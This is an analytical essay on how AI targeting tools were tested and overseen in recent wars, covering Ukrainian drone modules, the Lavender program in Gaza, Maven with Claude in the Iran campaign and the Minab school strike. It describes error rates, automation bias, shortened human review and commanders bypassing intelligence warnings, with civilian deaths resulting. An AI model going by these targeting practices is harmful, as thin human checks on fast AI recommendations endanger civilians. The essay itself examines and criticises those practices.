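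Civilian harm is particularly easy to miss. Much of the drone fighting takes place in a strip along the front that most civilians have left. A target-recognition system that confuses family cars with military vehicles could perform well there for months, then cause serious civilian harm in a town. Units earn points for hitting the enemy but none for turning down a doubtful target.

Users may also miss a danger that causes no visible failure. Early in the war, Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient. Kreps explains that the apps leaked metadata, which an enemy could analyse to learn about the users. Soldiers had tested the apps thoroughly for convenience, but they had no way of seeing this leak. The government banned Telegram on state-issued devices in September 2024, more than two years into the full-scale war.

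Ukrainian companies seem fairly realistic about their AI. Matviyuk, speaking for a Ukrainian drone maker, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. According to Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the outlet leaves the final strike decision to a person because the risk of hitting the wrong target is too high. This restraint is some of the best support for Horowitz's view that militaries hold back unreliable weapons, since these firms are under about as much pressure to automate as anyone. But they may be unable to automate more yet, and companies have good reason to sound careful when they talk to reporters.

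A system's success in Ukraine is weaker evidence of how it will perform in other wars. A module that finds Russian vehicles in open fields was trained on those vehicles and that terrain, and Maven's models did far worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan. Jamming, weather and the number of civilians nearby also differ between wars. A foreign buyer of a drone advertised as battle-tested should ask which version was used in combat and where, because the version on sale may be several updates newer.

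### Lavender and the check of a sample

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation into Lavender, a program that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza. The investigation's main sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. As Kane and Chaudhry summarise the findings, Lavender flagged some 37,000 people as suspected militants, officers put its error rate at 10%, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision.

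According to +972's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90% belonged to the armed groups, which is where the 10% error figure comes from. The army then approved wide use of the lists about two weeks into the war. If this account is right, the army measured the program's accuracy before relying on it heavily, and checking a random sample is a sensible way to do that.

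At an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have had no such connection. If the sample contained 300 names, the true number could easily be between about 2,500 and 5,000. These are not estimates of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. From the check, officers knew the list's error rate fairly accurately. They used the list anyway, so this was more a decision about acceptable risk than a failure to test.

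The sample also left out much of what matters in a strike. +972's sources said that commanders changed the score a person needed to count as a target. Lowering the score brings in weaker cases, so an error rate measured at one cut-off doesn't apply at another. A correct name also doesn't show where the person is or who is with him. The sources said the military bombed suspects in their homes at night and, in the early weeks, accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. Under that rule, even a program that made no errors could have contributed to many civilian deaths.

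Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work for one person. The sources said reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check would catch the program's mistake if it picked a woman, but not if it picked a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition and the military's own rules. Both accounts describe software that helped analysts organise information about suspects, but they differ on how much the analysts then decided for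 themselves.

Kreps proposes recording the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence for every AI recommendation, so that investigators can later reconstruct the decision. The public knows even less about the Gospel, another Israeli system that generates targeting recommendations. Kreps notes that public reporting doesn't make clear what data it uses.

Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not oblige it to conduct a legal weapons review. There is no public sign that an independent office ran an operational test of Lavender. The remaining checks were the sample check, the analysts' review, and whatever legal advice and command approval each strike required. The analysts' review, legal advice and command approval dealt with one target at a time. Only the sample check measured the program itself, and staff from the organisation that wanted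 the targets appear to have run it.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. They add that Project Maven now puts the pace at up to 5,000 targets in a day.

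Accounts differ on what the software did. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped to choose weapons for them. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and does not create targets directly. Some targets came from intelligence files that existed long before the war. The claim that AI chose 1,000 targets is therefore probably too strong, although staff could hardly have prepared the list so quickly without the software.

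As Kane and Chaudhry described it in August 2026, the American targeting doctrine, Joint Publication 3-60, calls for positive identification of each target, an estimate of harm to civilians weighed against military necessity, and a legal review before a commander approves the strike. None of these steps includes checking how often the software that proposed the target is wrong. The steps also take time. If they took half an hour of one person's work per target, 5,000 targets would need 2,500 hours, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts. Software that finds targets faster gives each reviewer more work unless the military also hires more reviewers or shortens the review.

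The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is a reasonable rule for assigning blame, but as a safeguard it relies on people who have less time for each decision as the software gets faster.

According to Kane and Chaudhry, nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. The Pentagon may hold unpublished measurements, so the claim about insiders is hard to confirm.

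An older strike shows why counting correct identifications would not be enough. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation with the monitoring group Airwars, describes the American raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were going home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

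If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. A test of vehicle detection would have counted this as a success, and even as a case where the software outperformed humans. The mistake was about who was inside, which the commander had to judge in the middle of a raid.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war with Iran, an American missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian figures are higher. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in late June he still said he did not think the United States was responsible. American officials familiar with the inquiry have said since March that it was.

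The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite pictures reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence separated the two by 2016 and the school had its own public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Officers at Central Command set the missile's coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building as a military target. An American analyst had recognised the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, an official told the Associated Press, but the people developing targets didn't know.

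Investigators considered early on whether AI was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that they thought the error was an ordinary human failure and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same from its own sources. A similar error occurred in 1999, long before Maven, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency and military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

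Reports in July made the error look less like an oversight. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. The commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the platform for developing targets contained the alerts. Commanders therefore skipped an existing check, which is close to what Scharre would expect, although the check was on a target and not on a weapon.

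*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report based on officials involved in the unreleased internal review. The officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. The Pentagon had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. Erfan's headline mentions only AI as a cause, and his website is openly hostile to the Trump administration.

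The September account doesn't necessarily contradict the March one. In neither account did the software invent a target or mistake a school for a barracks. Some of Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. If so, they relied on the program for a check it wasn't making, which is a form of automation bias. It is less clear how this fits with the warnings that commanders bypassed, and only the full report is likely to explain that. The warnings may have appeared in a different part of the system, or to different people.

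Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, describes a simpler check suggested by targeting experts, in which software compares targets with public services such as Google Maps and sends any anomaly to a person. Either check might have saved the school if commanders had not bypassed the new warnings too.

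Ordinary accuracy tests would not have found this problem, because Maven could have labelled every vehicle in a set of test images correctly and still passed on an old database entry. Testers might have found it with a realistic operational test, by putting a few out-of-date entries into an exercise, including a school on a former military site, and watching whether anyone noticed. They would also have learned what staff believed Maven was checking. Directive 3000.09 did not require such a test, because Maven only recommended targets.

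Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. Lawfare likewise blames the Pentagon's practice rather than any use of AI in targeting. Both seem right about responsibility, but the choice of software still matters if it lets a smaller staff approve targets faster than they can check the files.

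The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. Central Command received the independent investigation's findings in April, while strikes on Iran continued, and let only a few officers see the details, according to Cohen's sources. By early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which intelligence analysts review all the relevant material. An American official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came from failures going back years. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and published details in less than a month. It does not appear to have published the Minab report by early December.

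### Before use, during use or never in public

| System | Measured before use | Measured during use | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drone modules | Trials on ranges and with units | Hits, on video; apparently no systematic count of wrong targets | Claims by makers and officials |
| Lavender in Gaza | Reportedly, a check of several hundred names | No known check | About 90% correct, from anonymous officers; the military disputes the wider account |
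| Maven with Claude in Iran | An Army comparison of an older Maven; Pentagon evaluations of Claude | No known error rate | Speed and number of strikes |

Of the militaries in these wars, Ukraine's measures AI performance the most, mainly because its soldiers can see whether a drone hits the tank. Staff who send a building's coordinates to a missile crew hundreds of miles away learn much less from the explosion. A damage assessment may confirm that the missile hit the coordinates it was given even though those coordinates were wrong, as happened in Minab.

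Most of what is known about Gaza and Iran comes from people with an interest in how events are described. Officers who speak anonymously may want to expose a wrong or blame another agency. The Washington Post (2026) interviewed more than a dozen people for its report on the strike on a school in Minab, and none agreed to be named. Militaries have reasons to deny mistakes, and suppliers have reasons to blame the user. The Minab strike was real, but Iran's government controlled access to the area and used the dead children in its propaganda, which made the details harder for outsiders to check. The strike also drew attention because so many children died. If a missile had hit an empty warehouse because of an error by Maven, the strike might have been recorded as a success.

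There is also no comparison group. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair reply to advocates who say it did. But a rise in civilian deaths after the software arrived doesn't show that it was less accurate than people. If analysts working by hand approve 1,000 strikes and 5% hit the wrong target, while analysts with AI approve 3,000 and 3% do, wrong strikes rise from 50 to 90 even though the error rate falls.

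The Pentagon could avoid part of this problem without waiting for another war. It still has the target files from before February 2026 and presumably now knows that some of the entries were wrong. It could give those files to two groups of analysts, one working by hand and the other using the new version of Maven, allow both the same amount of time, and count how many schools each group approved for bombing.
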